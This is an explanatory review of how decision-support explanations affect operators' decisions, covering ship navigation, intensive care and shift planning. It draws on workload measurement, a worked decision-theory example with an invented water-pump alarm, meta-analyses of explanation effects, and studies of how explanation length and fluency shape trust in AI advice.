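# Explanation formats for decision-support systems: making explanations that operators can use and judge

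## What decision-support explanations are and what an operator does with them

A decision-support system is software that recommends an action, or predicts something relevant to one, for an operator, the person who makes the final decision. Ships, hospitals and control rooms use such systems. Many of these systems show an explanation next to the recommendation, such as a line of reasons, a chart, a shaded region on an image, or a comparison with the runner-up option. The explanation format is the designer's choice of content, amount, form and timing for that explanation.

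The operator's situation varies a lot between settings. On a ship's bridge, a collision-avoidance system tracks nearby vessels and proposes a change of course or speed, and the navigator either approves it or takes control of the ship. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) built a display for this task and tried it with four experienced deck officers. The display shows the proposed route beside the original route and one alternative, along with the proposal's main advantage over each, such as a wider passing distance.

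An intensive-care physician treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has to set the next hour's doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues put 19 physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin and a nurse. Each physician chose doses first. A screen then showed the decision-support system's doses, some of them unsafe, with four kinds of explanation at once. The physician could then keep or change the prescription.

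A hospital ward manager draws up shift plans weeks ahead. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a prototype with 16 hospital staff, 12 of them shift planners. The prototype forecasts how much care the ward will need and how many staff will be absent, then suggests changes one shift at a time. When it suggests giving a nurse the day off, a line of grey text below gives the reason, for instance that it reduces overstaffing. Unlike a navigator, a planner can leave all this on the screen and come back to it later.

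Reliance means following a recommendation. Overreliance means following a wrong one, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. Both labels depend on whether the recommendation was right, so an operator who had good reasons to follow a wrong one still counts as overrelying. Seafarers worry about overreliance in particular. Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, surveyed 66 maritime professionals and students about a collision-avoidance assistant, and one respondent feared that the officer on watch "would stop thinking by himself".

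Complementary performance is a stricter standard, which requires the person and system together to do better than either does alone. If a physician alone gets 80 doses in 100 right and the system alone gets 85, the two together have to get more than 85 right. Even then, the improvement may come from the recommendation alone. An explanation should therefore be compared with AI-only support, which gives the same recommendation without an explanation. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pools earlier experiments and finds that the average gain over AI-only support is small.

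### Usable and appraisable

An explanation is usable if the operator can understand and apply it within the time and attention available. It can be usable without being appraisable, that is, without letting the operator tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

Suppose software labels a customer review as positive and highlights the words that weighed most in the label. A reader can take in the highlights at a glance but can't tell from them whether the label is right, because a highlighted "wonderful" looks the same whether the reviewer meant it or was being sarcastic. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses this kind of highlighting as its example of an explanation that reassures people even when the system errs, and points to user studies in which it helped no more than showing the system's confidence.

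The shift-planning prototype is the opposite case. Rollwagen and colleagues drew a shaded band around each forecast, wide on days when the forecast was uncertain. The band shows which forecasts to doubt, which is what a planner needs to appraise them, but most participants couldn't read it. When asked to name the days on which the care forecast was least uncertain, participants scored 0.38 on average, where 1 means naming all the right days and no wrong ones. On the same display, they scored 0.94 when asked which days needed action.

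### From printed rules to opaque models

The first well-known system to explain its reasoning was MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections. It applied if-then rules taken from experts. When it asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY to see the rule behind the question. MYCIN already had the organism's stain, shape and response to oxygen. Given those facts, the rule treated an infection from outside the hospital as strong evidence (0.8 on the program's certainty scale) for one family of bacteria. Typing WHY again showed why the program was trying to identify the family, and HOW showed the basis for a fact it had already listed. In a session reproduced by Scott, Clancey and colleagues in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, one answer to HOW is "You said so", with the number of the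 question. The project's own history, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, traces the feature to a debugging command called RULE, which displayed program code. It also describes a large limitation, which was that MYCIN could print a rule but contained no information about why the rule held.

*The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations* complained that, for years afterwards, builders of such knowledge-based systems assumed the systems should explain themselves, without any theory of why a user would want an explanation. In 1999 Gregor and Benbasat reviewed the experiments in *Explanations from intelligent systems* and found that explanations matter to users when something looks anomalous, when they want to learn, and when they lack a particular piece of knowledge for the problem at hand. Users ignored explanations that took too much effort to get. The review also predicted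 that explanations would be more persuasive if they justified the knowledge they offered, which MYCIN's did not. A modern machine-learning model typically has no list of rules to print, only a very large set of numbers fitted to data, so researchers developed methods that explain a finished model from outside. According to Haag, the most common include feature attribution, which shows how much each input pushed the model towards its output, and the counterfactual explanation, which gives a change in the inputs that would have changed the output.

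That shift made it important to distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones, a distinction that hardly arose for MYCIN. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the recommendation, and plausible if it seems right to the reader. MYCIN's printed rules were almost automatically faithful because the program had just used them. Methods that explain a model from outside only approximate it, as Fok and Weld note, and an approximation can be plausible while missing what the model did. In an extreme example, the sepsis experiment, Nagendran and colleagues invented the recommendations, so the explanations on the screen described the reasoning of a system that did not exist. The physicians still rated the explanations' usefulness at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Faithfulness doesn't guarantee a good recommendation either, because a program can accurately report a bad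 rule.

### Workload and the NASA Task Load Index

Reading an explanation adds to the operator's cognitive load, the demand that a task and its display place on working memory. Working memory is the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. Jose and colleagues concluded from ship's officers' ratings that the explanations added workload. One officer paid them little attention in a simple encounter because the drawn route was enough. Another thought they could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. The study had four officers, who could pause and rewind the recordings, so it can't show whether the added workload or the faster reactions would matter more at sea.

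The usual measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the common tools in user studies of explanations. After a task, the operator rates six dimensions: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration.

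In the original procedure, the operator then picks from each pair of dimensions the one that contributed more to the workload. The six dimensions make 15 pairs, and a dimension's weight is the number of times the operator picked it, divided by 15. The overall score is the sum of the six ratings, each multiplied by its weight. An operator who rates mental demand at 80 out of 100 and picks it in all five of its pairs adds 80 × 5/15, or about 27 points, to the total. Physical demand, which seldom matters at a screen, can get a weight of zero. One weakness of the method is that the operator cannot directly mark two dimensions as equally important (Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues, 2022, *Weight watchers*). Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings.

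The index measures how the work felt to the operator. An operator can feel comfortable while following bad advice, so a low score is not evidence of good decisions. A single score also reflects both the task and the explanation. To find out how much burden the explanation adds, a researcher has to compare it with AI-only support on the same task.

### From noticing an explanation to acting on the recommendation

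An operator notices an explanation, understands it, judges its value, may check the recommendation, and then acts. People skip steps and go back, but the sequence is useful for finding where an explanation went wrong, because problems at different steps need different remedies.

Three of the 16 participants in the shift-planning study didn't notice the explanations at all, although the text was directly under each suggestion. Small type or a crowded screen can cause this, and if the explanation is behind a button, operators may never press it. An operator who never saw the explanation has in effect received AI-only support, and a designer who doesn't know this may rewrite text that the operator never read.

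Operators can misread an explanation. Participants who struggled with the uncertainty band often looked for its highest or lowest point, when the information lay in its width. These errors persisted despite an on-screen note describing how to read the band. Operators who misread an explanation may be quite sure that they have understood it. MYCIN's builders found that the program also sometimes misinterpreted users' questions, because some simple questions could mean four or five different things depending on what the user already knew.

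Judging means deciding how far the explanation supports the recommendation. The typical failure is to count the mere presence of an explanation as support. With explanations on the screen, the shift planners and nurses gave a larger share of their gaze to the suggestions (a median of 23.7%, up from 18.8%) and a smaller share to the shift plan (63.5%, down from 71.2%). They accepted 4.50 of six suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without. Rollwagen and colleagues infer that the text reassured participants and took the place of looking at the plan. This is a reasonable reading of the gaze data, but the study did not score whether each acceptance was correct, so it can't show that anyone decided worse.

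The physicians seem to have judged the recommendation more than its explanation. They fixated on the system's screen about 962 times per scenario when the recommended dose was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, and fixations on the dose itself accounted for nearly all of the difference. The explanations drew an average of 94 fixations in unsafe scenarios and 75 in safe ones, but Nagendran and colleagues had too few participants to distinguish this gap from chance. The physicians most likely recognised a bad dose from their own training. Their ratings of an explanation's usefulness also did not track how much they had looked at it, which is a good reason not to evaluate explanations by asking people whether they liked them.

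An operator who is unsure about a recommendation can check it. A recommendation is verifiable if checking it with the explanation's help takes less effort than working out the answer alone. In Fok and Weld's maze example, the system answers that a way through exists and highlights the path, which a person can trace far faster than they could find it. Few real tasks are this easy to check, and people often don't check even when they could. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), 56 clinically trained people looked for fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, with advice that was wrong in a quarter of cases. Some participants could open a card describing where on the image to look and what to look for.

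When the advice was wrong, participants without the card adopted it with no recorded check in 37.5% of trials, compared with 31.0% for those with the card. This comparison somewhat overstates the card's benefit, because opening the card counted as a check and only one group could open it. The eye tracking is better evidence. When the advice was wrong, participants with the card looked at the X-ray for 5.12 seconds, compared with 4.26 seconds for those without it.

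The operator's last step is to act, and even a well-understood explanation may not change that action. Jirak and colleagues' respondents mostly found the assistant's output easy to understand, but mostly disagreed that it had changed what they intended to do. The assistant was always right in that survey and the respondents usually were too, so there was little to change. Other people can also influence the action. In the intensive-care simulation reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones but let some unsafe ones through, and a colleague's intervention could sway a minority of the physicians towards unsafe advice.

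Sometimes the operator wants an action that the system doesn't offer. In one encounter with two oncoming ships, three of the four officers in Jose and colleagues' study declined the proposed manoeuvre because they wanted to contact the other vessels and then take a course that departs from the collision regulations. A clearer explanation of the proposed manoeuvre would not have resolved that disagreement.

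### An invented example: the pump alarm

This example uses an invented water plant and round numbers. Each time a pump raises an alarm, a decision-support system recommends either shutting the pump down or keeping it running, and the operator on duty decides. If the operator misses a real fault, the damage and lost supply come to 10 units. A needless shutdown loses 1 unit, and a right decision loses nothing.

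| Recommendation | State of the pump | Cost if the operator follows it | Cost if the operator rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Faulty | 0 | 10 (underreliance) |
| Shut down | Sound | 1 (overreliance) | 0 |
| Carry on | Faulty | 10 (overreliance) | 0 |
| Carry on | Sound | 0 | 1 (underreliance) |

Overreliance and underreliance each appear twice in the table, once at a cost of 1 and once at a cost of 10. An explanation that helps operators avoid ten needless shutdowns saves the plant 10 units, but that saving is lost if the explanation also leads them to ignore one real fault.

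## Work out what an explanation can add to the decision

Before designing an explanation for the pump alarm, a designer can calculate the most that any explanation could improve operators' decisions. If operators already decide almost as well as the available information allows, even a perfect explanation can help only a little. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) describes how to calculate this limit using decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty.

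The calculation starts from the actions open to the operator (shut down or carry on) and the possible states (the pump is faulty or sound). The operator doesn't know the state when deciding. The utility, u(a, s), is the score for taking action a in state s. For the pump, it is the negative of the cost, so a missed fault scores −10 and a needless shutdown −1. The designer also needs records of past alarms that show how often each sensor reading coincided with a fault.

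### The most that the readings can save

Imagine an ideal reasoner who knows the general odds of a fault but nothing about the particular alarm. This reasoner has to choose the same action every time, and the best average result is

R(∅) = max over a of E[u(a, s)]

where E is the average over the states, weighted by their probabilities. In words: work out the average result of each action and take the better one. A reasoner who also sees the readings, x, can choose a different action for each reading:

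R(X) = E over x of { max over a of E[u(a, s) | x] }

R(X) is the average result of taking the best action for each reading, weighted by how often each reading occurs. Guo and colleagues call R(X) the benchmark because nobody with the same information can do better on average. They call R(X) − R(∅) the theoretical value of explanation.

Suppose 30% of alarms at the water plant come from a faulty pump. Over 1,000 alarms, always shutting down causes 700 needless shutdowns, a loss of 0.70 units per alarm, while always carrying on misses 300 faults, a loss of 3.00 units per alarm. Without the readings, the best policy is therefore to shut down every time, which gives R(∅) = −0.70.

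The readings sort the alarms into two groups. Group A has 400 of the 1,000 alarms, and 280 of them (70%) are faulty. Group B has the other 600, and only 20 (3.33%) are faulty. In group A, shutting down costs 120 units in total and carrying on costs 2,800. In group B, shutting down costs 580 and carrying on costs 200. The best policy using the readings is therefore to shut down in group A and carry on in group B, which costs 320 units, or 0.32 per alarm. The gain from the readings is at most 0.70 − 0.32 = 0.38 per alarm.

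The two actions cost the same on average when the chance of a fault is 1 in 11 (about 9.1%). Information has no value for the decision unless it moves an alarm's chance of a fault across that threshold. An extra sensor might split group A into alarms with a 60% chance of a fault and alarms with an 80% chance. This would improve the forecast, but the operator should shut down in both cases. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) applies the same test to human judgement. An expert may know something that an algorithm missed, but that knowledge has decision value only if it changes the best action.

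The costs matter as much as the odds. If a missed fault cost 40 units instead of 10, the line would fall to about 2.4%. The best policy would then be to shut down at every alarm, so the readings would not improve the decision. When the costs are uncertain, Guo and colleagues repeat the calculation over a range of lines and take the worst case.

Images and text need an extra step. Every chest X-ray is unique, so a reasoner who treated each one as its own group would look perfect on past cases but be useless on new ones. Guo and colleagues therefore merge similar cases into groups and check that these work nearly as well on cases they had set aside. In their example of a physician deciding whether to order a biopsy, ideal use of the patient's information raised the average score by about 0.12, or roughly 25%.

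### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

No explanation appears in the formula for the theoretical value of explanation. This follows from a result that Guo and colleagues prove. If software computes an explanation, Z, from the inputs, X, and its own recommendation, Ŷ, then

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

An explanation can't change the best result an ideal reasoner can reach from the inputs and the recommendation. The reasoner can already compute the explanation from them, so being given it can't improve the result, and it can't make the result worse because the reasoner can ignore it. By the same argument, the recommendation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who has all of the system's inputs.

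An explanation might say that vibration is high and that high vibration suggests a worn bearing. The ideal reasoner learns nothing from this, because it has already seen the vibration reading and knows how often high vibration goes with a fault. The explanation does give a new fact to an operator whose screen shows the recommendation but not the readings. If the operator can already see everything the system used, the explanation can help only by making up for human limits.

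Those limits take several forms. An operator who glances at forty numbers may get only a rough impression of them, and an explanation helps if it is easier to use than the numbers. Another operator may know the odds but choose inconsistently under time pressure. An explanation can help this operator by showing how likely the recommendation is to be right, and so how much weight to give it. A trainee who doesn't know how readings relate to faults can't judge a reason at all, and needs the display to state directly how likely the recommendation is to be right. Guo and colleagues dispute Fok and Weld's view that an explanation must make the recommendation verifiable, because an explanation can help people use the information they already have.

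### Comparing real operators with the benchmark

The theoretical value includes gains that operators already make without an explanation. To subtract those, the designer records operators' decisions when they have the AI's support but no explanation, then calculates R(H), the best result an ideal reasoner could get from those decisions alone. The human-complementary value is R(X) − R(H), the possible gain that operators do not yet make.

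The behavioural value is how much the explanation actually changes operators' average utility. To measure it, the designer gives the explanation to some operators at random, gives the others AI-only support, and subtracts the second group's average utility from the first's, which can give a negative value.

In the pump example, suppose the system makes the best use of the readings by recommending a shutdown in group A and continued operation in group B. The measurements in the two middle rows of this table are invented, and the counts are per 1,000 alarms.

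| Who decides | Needless shutdowns | Missed faults | Cost per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner without the readings | 700 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Operators with AI-only support | 410 | 10 | 0.51 |
| Operators with an explanation | 265 | 15 | 0.415 |
| Ideal reasoner with the readings | 120 | 20 | 0.32 |

With AI-only support, the operators follow every recommendation to shut down but overrule half of the recommendations to carry on. An ideal reasoner who saw only their decisions would copy them, because 41% of the pumps they shut down are faulty, compared with 3.3% of the pumps they leave running. R(H) is therefore −0.51, and the human-complementary value is 0.51 − 0.32 = 0.19. With the explanation, the operators overrule only a quarter of the recommendations to carry on. The behavioural value is 0.51 − 0.415 = 0.095, which is half of the human-complementary value.

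The number of missed faults rises as the cost falls. A plant manager who finds 20 missed faults unacceptable probably thinks a missed fault costs more than 10 units, and should redo the calculation with a higher figure.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) expresses the realised effect of AI help as the most that its information could add, minus a penalty for the way people use it. If the plant's operators would have shut down every time without the system, its advice could save them up to 0.38 per alarm. With AI-only support they save 0.19, so the penalty is the remaining 0.19. When the penalty is larger than the value of the information, the help makes decisions worse.

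Some operators do worse than a reasoner who has no readings. If they carried on in 100 of the group A alarms and in all of group B, they would miss 90 faults and lose 0.99 units per alarm. An explanation might then produce a large gain, but a notice telling them to shut down at every alarm would by itself save 0.29 units per alarm. Guo and colleagues regard this pattern in an experiment as a sign of poor task design.

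Operators can also know things that the sensors don't measure. If they could hear grinding in 10 of the 20 faulty group B pumps, and never in a healthy one, shutting those 10 down would reduce the lowest possible cost to 0.22. To check for such knowledge, the designer can add the operators' decisions to the readings and see whether the ideal reasoner's result improves.

Guo and colleagues tried the method on two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the value in the text, which left a lot to gain. Accuracy rose by 0.10 when the display highlighted the words that mattered most to the model, by 0.08 when it showed similar reviews, and by 0.07 when it highlighted random words. Random highlighting gives no information about the model's reasons, so much of the gain may have come from something else,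 such as closer reading.

In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. The explanations contained almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, and accuracy changed by between −0.02 and 0.01. Guo and colleagues argue that their calculation would have predicted this. But they made it after the results were known, and for only two experiments, so the evidence is encouraging rather than conclusive.

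A designer can also build the explanation around information that people miss. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, adapted SHAP, a common feature-attribution method, to highlight information that people hadn't used in their own decisions. When shown with the AI's predictions, the adapted version reduced errors more than ordinary SHAP did.

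### Haag's meta-analysis

Few experimenters calculate a benchmark, but many have measured whether explanations improve accuracy. Haag searched three databases, followed citations in both directions, and ended up with 27 articles covering 33 studies. All the studies scored decisions as right or wrong and used a separate group of participants for each kind of support. About 4,589 people took part in the comparisons with no support, and 7,706 in the comparisons with AI-only support.

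Haag pooled results from different tasks using a standardized effect, which is the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how much individuals' scores vary.

| Comparison | Standardized effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained recommendation against no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained recommendation against AI-only support | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
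| Against AI-only support, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Against AI-only support, feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Against AI-only support, similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Against AI-only support, counterfactual explanations | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Most of the 0.52 comes from the recommendation, so a vendor who quotes a figure like it as the benefit of explanations is overstating that benefit. Even 0.09 is probably too high. The effect in the four studies at high risk of bias was 0.28, and without them the pooled figure falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. In the 17 studies at low risk, the effect was 0.05, which isn't significant either. A common weakness was that researchers had not described how they assigned people to groups.

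The differences between the types of explanation could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.49). The types may still differ in how well they work, because the intervals for similar examples and counterfactual explanations are wide enough to include a modest benefit or a modest harm. A designer therefore has no good reason to prefer one type based on these averages. Haag suspects that an explanation's effect depends on whether its form suits the task, but the pooled studies didn't measure that.

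### An effect of 0.09 in practice

Multiplying 0.09 by the standard deviation of accuracy in a comparable group converts the 0.09 to percentage points. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment with 110 people whose accuracy after AI advice had a standard deviation of 6 to 10 points, depending on the condition. With that standard deviation, 0.09 is between half a point and one point, or at most one more right decision in every 100.

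Some explanations help more than the average in Haag's analysis. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with AI-only support and 82.7% with explanations, a gain of 2.8 points. Haag's average effect would be about one point here, because the confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of roughly 10 to 13 points. However, each dermatologist worked under both conditions, and Haag excluded studies with this design because practice under one condition can affect performance under the other.

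An effect of 0.09 is also hard to detect. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations outscores a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5% of the time. A trial would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, so one with 20 operators per group would almost always miss it.

A small gain in accuracy can still be worth having. At the water plant, one more right decision per 100 alarms means ten more per 1,000. That saves 10 units if all ten prevent needless shutdowns, and 100 units if all ten prevent missed faults. The designer has to weigh this saving against the time operators spend reading 1,000 explanations.

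### When the system alone does better

Haag's comparison leaves open whether the operator and the system together beat the system alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) had already pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. (Guo, Ustun and Hullman cite this as 370 studies, but many experiments contributed several effect sizes.) On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, so there was no complementary performance.

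Explanations made no significant difference to either result. This is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's, because Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments with explanations to separate experiments without them, and the experiments also differed in many other ways.

The relative skill of the person and the system mattered much more. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI alone did better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for several tasks. The AI scored 73% at spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, and the two together scored 69%. The AI also scored 73% at identifying birds, but people scored 81% and the two together scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better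 at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

For the hotel reviews, an explanation would have to raise accuracy by four points, several times the usual gain, just to match the system working alone. In such a case, a designer should ask what the human decision is for. There may be good legal or safety reasons to keep it, even though the system is more accurate on average without it.

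The pattern has held for newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and pool experiments on generative AI, and its October 2026 run covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Systems that gave explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). This doesn't contradict Haag's result, because the comparison was with people working alone and not with AI-only support. The analysis was also exploratory, and systems that give explanations may be better in other ways.

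### Feedback and learning

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn when the system was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviews how the experiments in the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis were run. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice or feedback. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants saw the right answer after each decision.

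Berger and colleagues then compared the combination with the better of the person and the AI, as the original meta-analysis had done. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse by 0.31 (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30, but this estimate is based on 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero (−0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

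Feedback could plausibly make explanations more useful, because people who see the right answer each time can learn which explanations tend to come with mistakes. Without it, they can judge an explanation only by how plausible it seems. But none of the experiments varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so the papers with feedback may have used tasks where people and AI work well together. The preprint, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (first posted in December 2025), concluded that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback. The published version says "mainly", which is closer to what the data can support.

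Real operators can learn from far more than 30 decisions, so short experiments may underrate explanations. But feedback at work is often late or missing. An inspection after a shutdown soon shows whether the pump was faulty, but a navigator who changes course and passes safely never finds out whether the original course was also safe. Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning.

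### Differences behind the averages

A small average effect can come from small effects everywhere or from gains and losses that cancel out. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of clinical studies, lists 13 that tested whether explanations improved performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. Counts like these exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because small studies of the same modest effect often get different results by chance.

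Large departures from the average seem to be uncommon in Haag's data. Chance could explain about half of the variation among the 68 comparisons with AI-only support. When Haag removed five unusual results, the share that chance could not explain fell to 15%, and the pooled effect hardly changed, at 0.10. A designer with no other evidence should therefore expect a small gain. Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks with a fixed set of answers, so it is a weaker guide to tasks such as setting a drug dose or planning a month of shifts.

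Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. Average accuracy doesn't show these differences, or which errors changed. With 30 fewer needless shutdowns and five more missed faults per 1,000 alarms, accuracy would rise by 2.5 points, but the plant's costs would rise by 20 units.

The designer can learn more about a particular task by first testing operators without explanations, as Guo, Ustun and Hullman recommend. If the plant's operators had already reduced their cost to 0.34 per alarm with AI support but no explanations, the best possible explanation of the same readings could save only 0.02, and the money would be better spent on another sensor.

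## How operators judge whether an explanation is credible

Operators usually can't directly verify whether a recommendation is right, so they judge its explanation by cues, such as how confident the wording sounds or whether the reasons match what they already believe. These cues can strongly influence operators even when they are unrelated to whether the recommendation is right.

### A good account of the system, or a right recommendation?

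Suppose the system at the water plant recommends shutting down a pump and gives high vibration as the reason. The operator can ask whether vibration really produced the recommendation and whether the pump is faulty. If the vibration sensor has come loose, the explanation may be faithful while the recommendation is wrong. If a clock error produced the recommendation but the pump happens to have a worn bearing, the recommendation is right even though the explanation is unfaithful.

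People often confuse whether an explanation supports an answer with whether it shows how the software reached that answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 16 people to think aloud while they answered questions with ChatGPT. This chatbot runs on a large language model, software that learns from huge amounts of text and writes answers in ordinary language. ChatGPT gave supporting details with its answers, but such details need not describe how the software works out an answer. Nine participants nonetheless thought the details partly reflected how ChatGPT had reached its answer, often because the text went step by step or linked to sources. Four participants, all of whom knew a lot about language models, rejected that idea.

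Even a faithful explanation may not help an operator judge the recommendation. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians from hospitals in 13 US states to diagnose patients from written cases and chest X-rays. Six cases came with an AI prediction, three of them from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted the parts of the X-ray the model had used.

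Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that explanations did not make up for bias in AI predictions. Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Unbiased predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with explanations. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with explanations, and the difference between those two drops could easily be chance.

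The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes on-screen explanations that highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this still had to conclude that a model relying on bone density was a poor guide to the patient's illness. Many may not have noticed, or may have thought the highlighted area was close enough to the lungs to be reasonable.

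### Fit with what the operator already believes

Operators readily accept explanations that agree with their beliefs, so agreement is only as reliable a cue as those beliefs. In a larger experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 US adults each answered eight factual questions. For each question, they saw one answer from an invented assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so most people would intuitively choose the wrong answer. When Theta gave only an answer, participants agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers and 67.2% of the right ones.

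People also like explanations that follow their own way of reasoning. *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) describes interviews in which users of a bird-identification app looked at mock-ups of several kinds of explanation. They preferred the kind that broke the identification down into features, because birders teach and share identifications that way. Users commonly complained that shaded heatmaps were "just highlighting the bird". This is evidence about what people like, but a list of familiar features can accompany a wrong identification just as easily as a right one.

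A system can also be right for reasons that look odd to a person. In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020) recall their earlier experiment, in which explanations that made little sense to people led them to underestimate the system's accuracy. Operators who judge an explanation mainly by how well it fits their own reasoning will tend to accept the system's advice when it repeats their mistakes and reject it when it could have corrected them.

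### Empty explanations, fluency and persuasion

People sometimes give weight to an explanation simply because it has the form of one. In a field experiment from the 1970s, Langer and colleagues found that people at a photocopier were more willing to let a stranger go first if the stranger gave a reason, even one as empty as needing to make copies. In 2019, Eiband and colleagues tested the same idea with 30 people using a software prototype that gave nutrition advice with a real explanation, an empty one or none. Those who got empty explanations reported about as much trust as those who got real ones. The groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a difference, and it did not measure the quality of decisions.

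Bansal and colleagues tested real explanations on a larger scale in 2021. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, right or wrong, and did not make their decisions more accurate. This is the standard finding against the hope that people will spot the flaw in an explanation and overrule the system.

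Language models have made credibility harder to judge because they can write a fluent case for almost any answer. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate how well Theta had justified its answers, on a scale from 1 to 7. When Theta gave an explanation, the average was 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Participants also said they would probably ask a follow-up question about 65.3% of the wrong answers without an explanation, but only 27.6% of those with one.

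An explanation's tone may matter less than one would expect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw facts about the person and an AI prediction, and some also read a short narrative in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The narratives were of similar length, and participants learned the right answer after each of 20 decisions.

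Accuracy hardly differed between the groups (p = 0.44), although the researchers had expected persuasion to lower it. Participants followed the prediction more often with a neutral narrative than with AI-only support (p = 0.03), and reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. The extremely persuasive narratives slowed participants down but did not raise reliance further, perhaps because participants found them unconvincing. Removing exaggerated wording therefore does not remove the main risk, since the neutral narrative was the one that clearly increased reliance.

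The breakdown into right and wrong predictions was exploratory, so it needs replicating. The result fits poorly with Berger and colleagues' suggestion that explanations help when people get feedback, because these participants got feedback every time and the explanations still did not improve accuracy. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of fluency from that of added content, because the narratives provided both.

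### Length and stated confidence

Longer explanations make people more confident in an answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer to an exam or trivia question was right. For 179 of them, the researchers paired some answers with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with only a statement of confidence such as "I am not sure". These participants' estimates were lowest for bare statements, higher for short explanations, and highest for long ones.

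The extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Using a participant's estimates to pick the right answer from a random pair, one right and one wrong, would succeed 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare statements of confidence, compared with 50% for blind guessing. The analysis favoured there being no real difference between the two formats. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so they had no good way to judge the content. Kim and colleagues point out that people tend to prefer long, detailed answers and that developers often train language models on such preferences, which is another reason answers may get longer without becoming more accurate.

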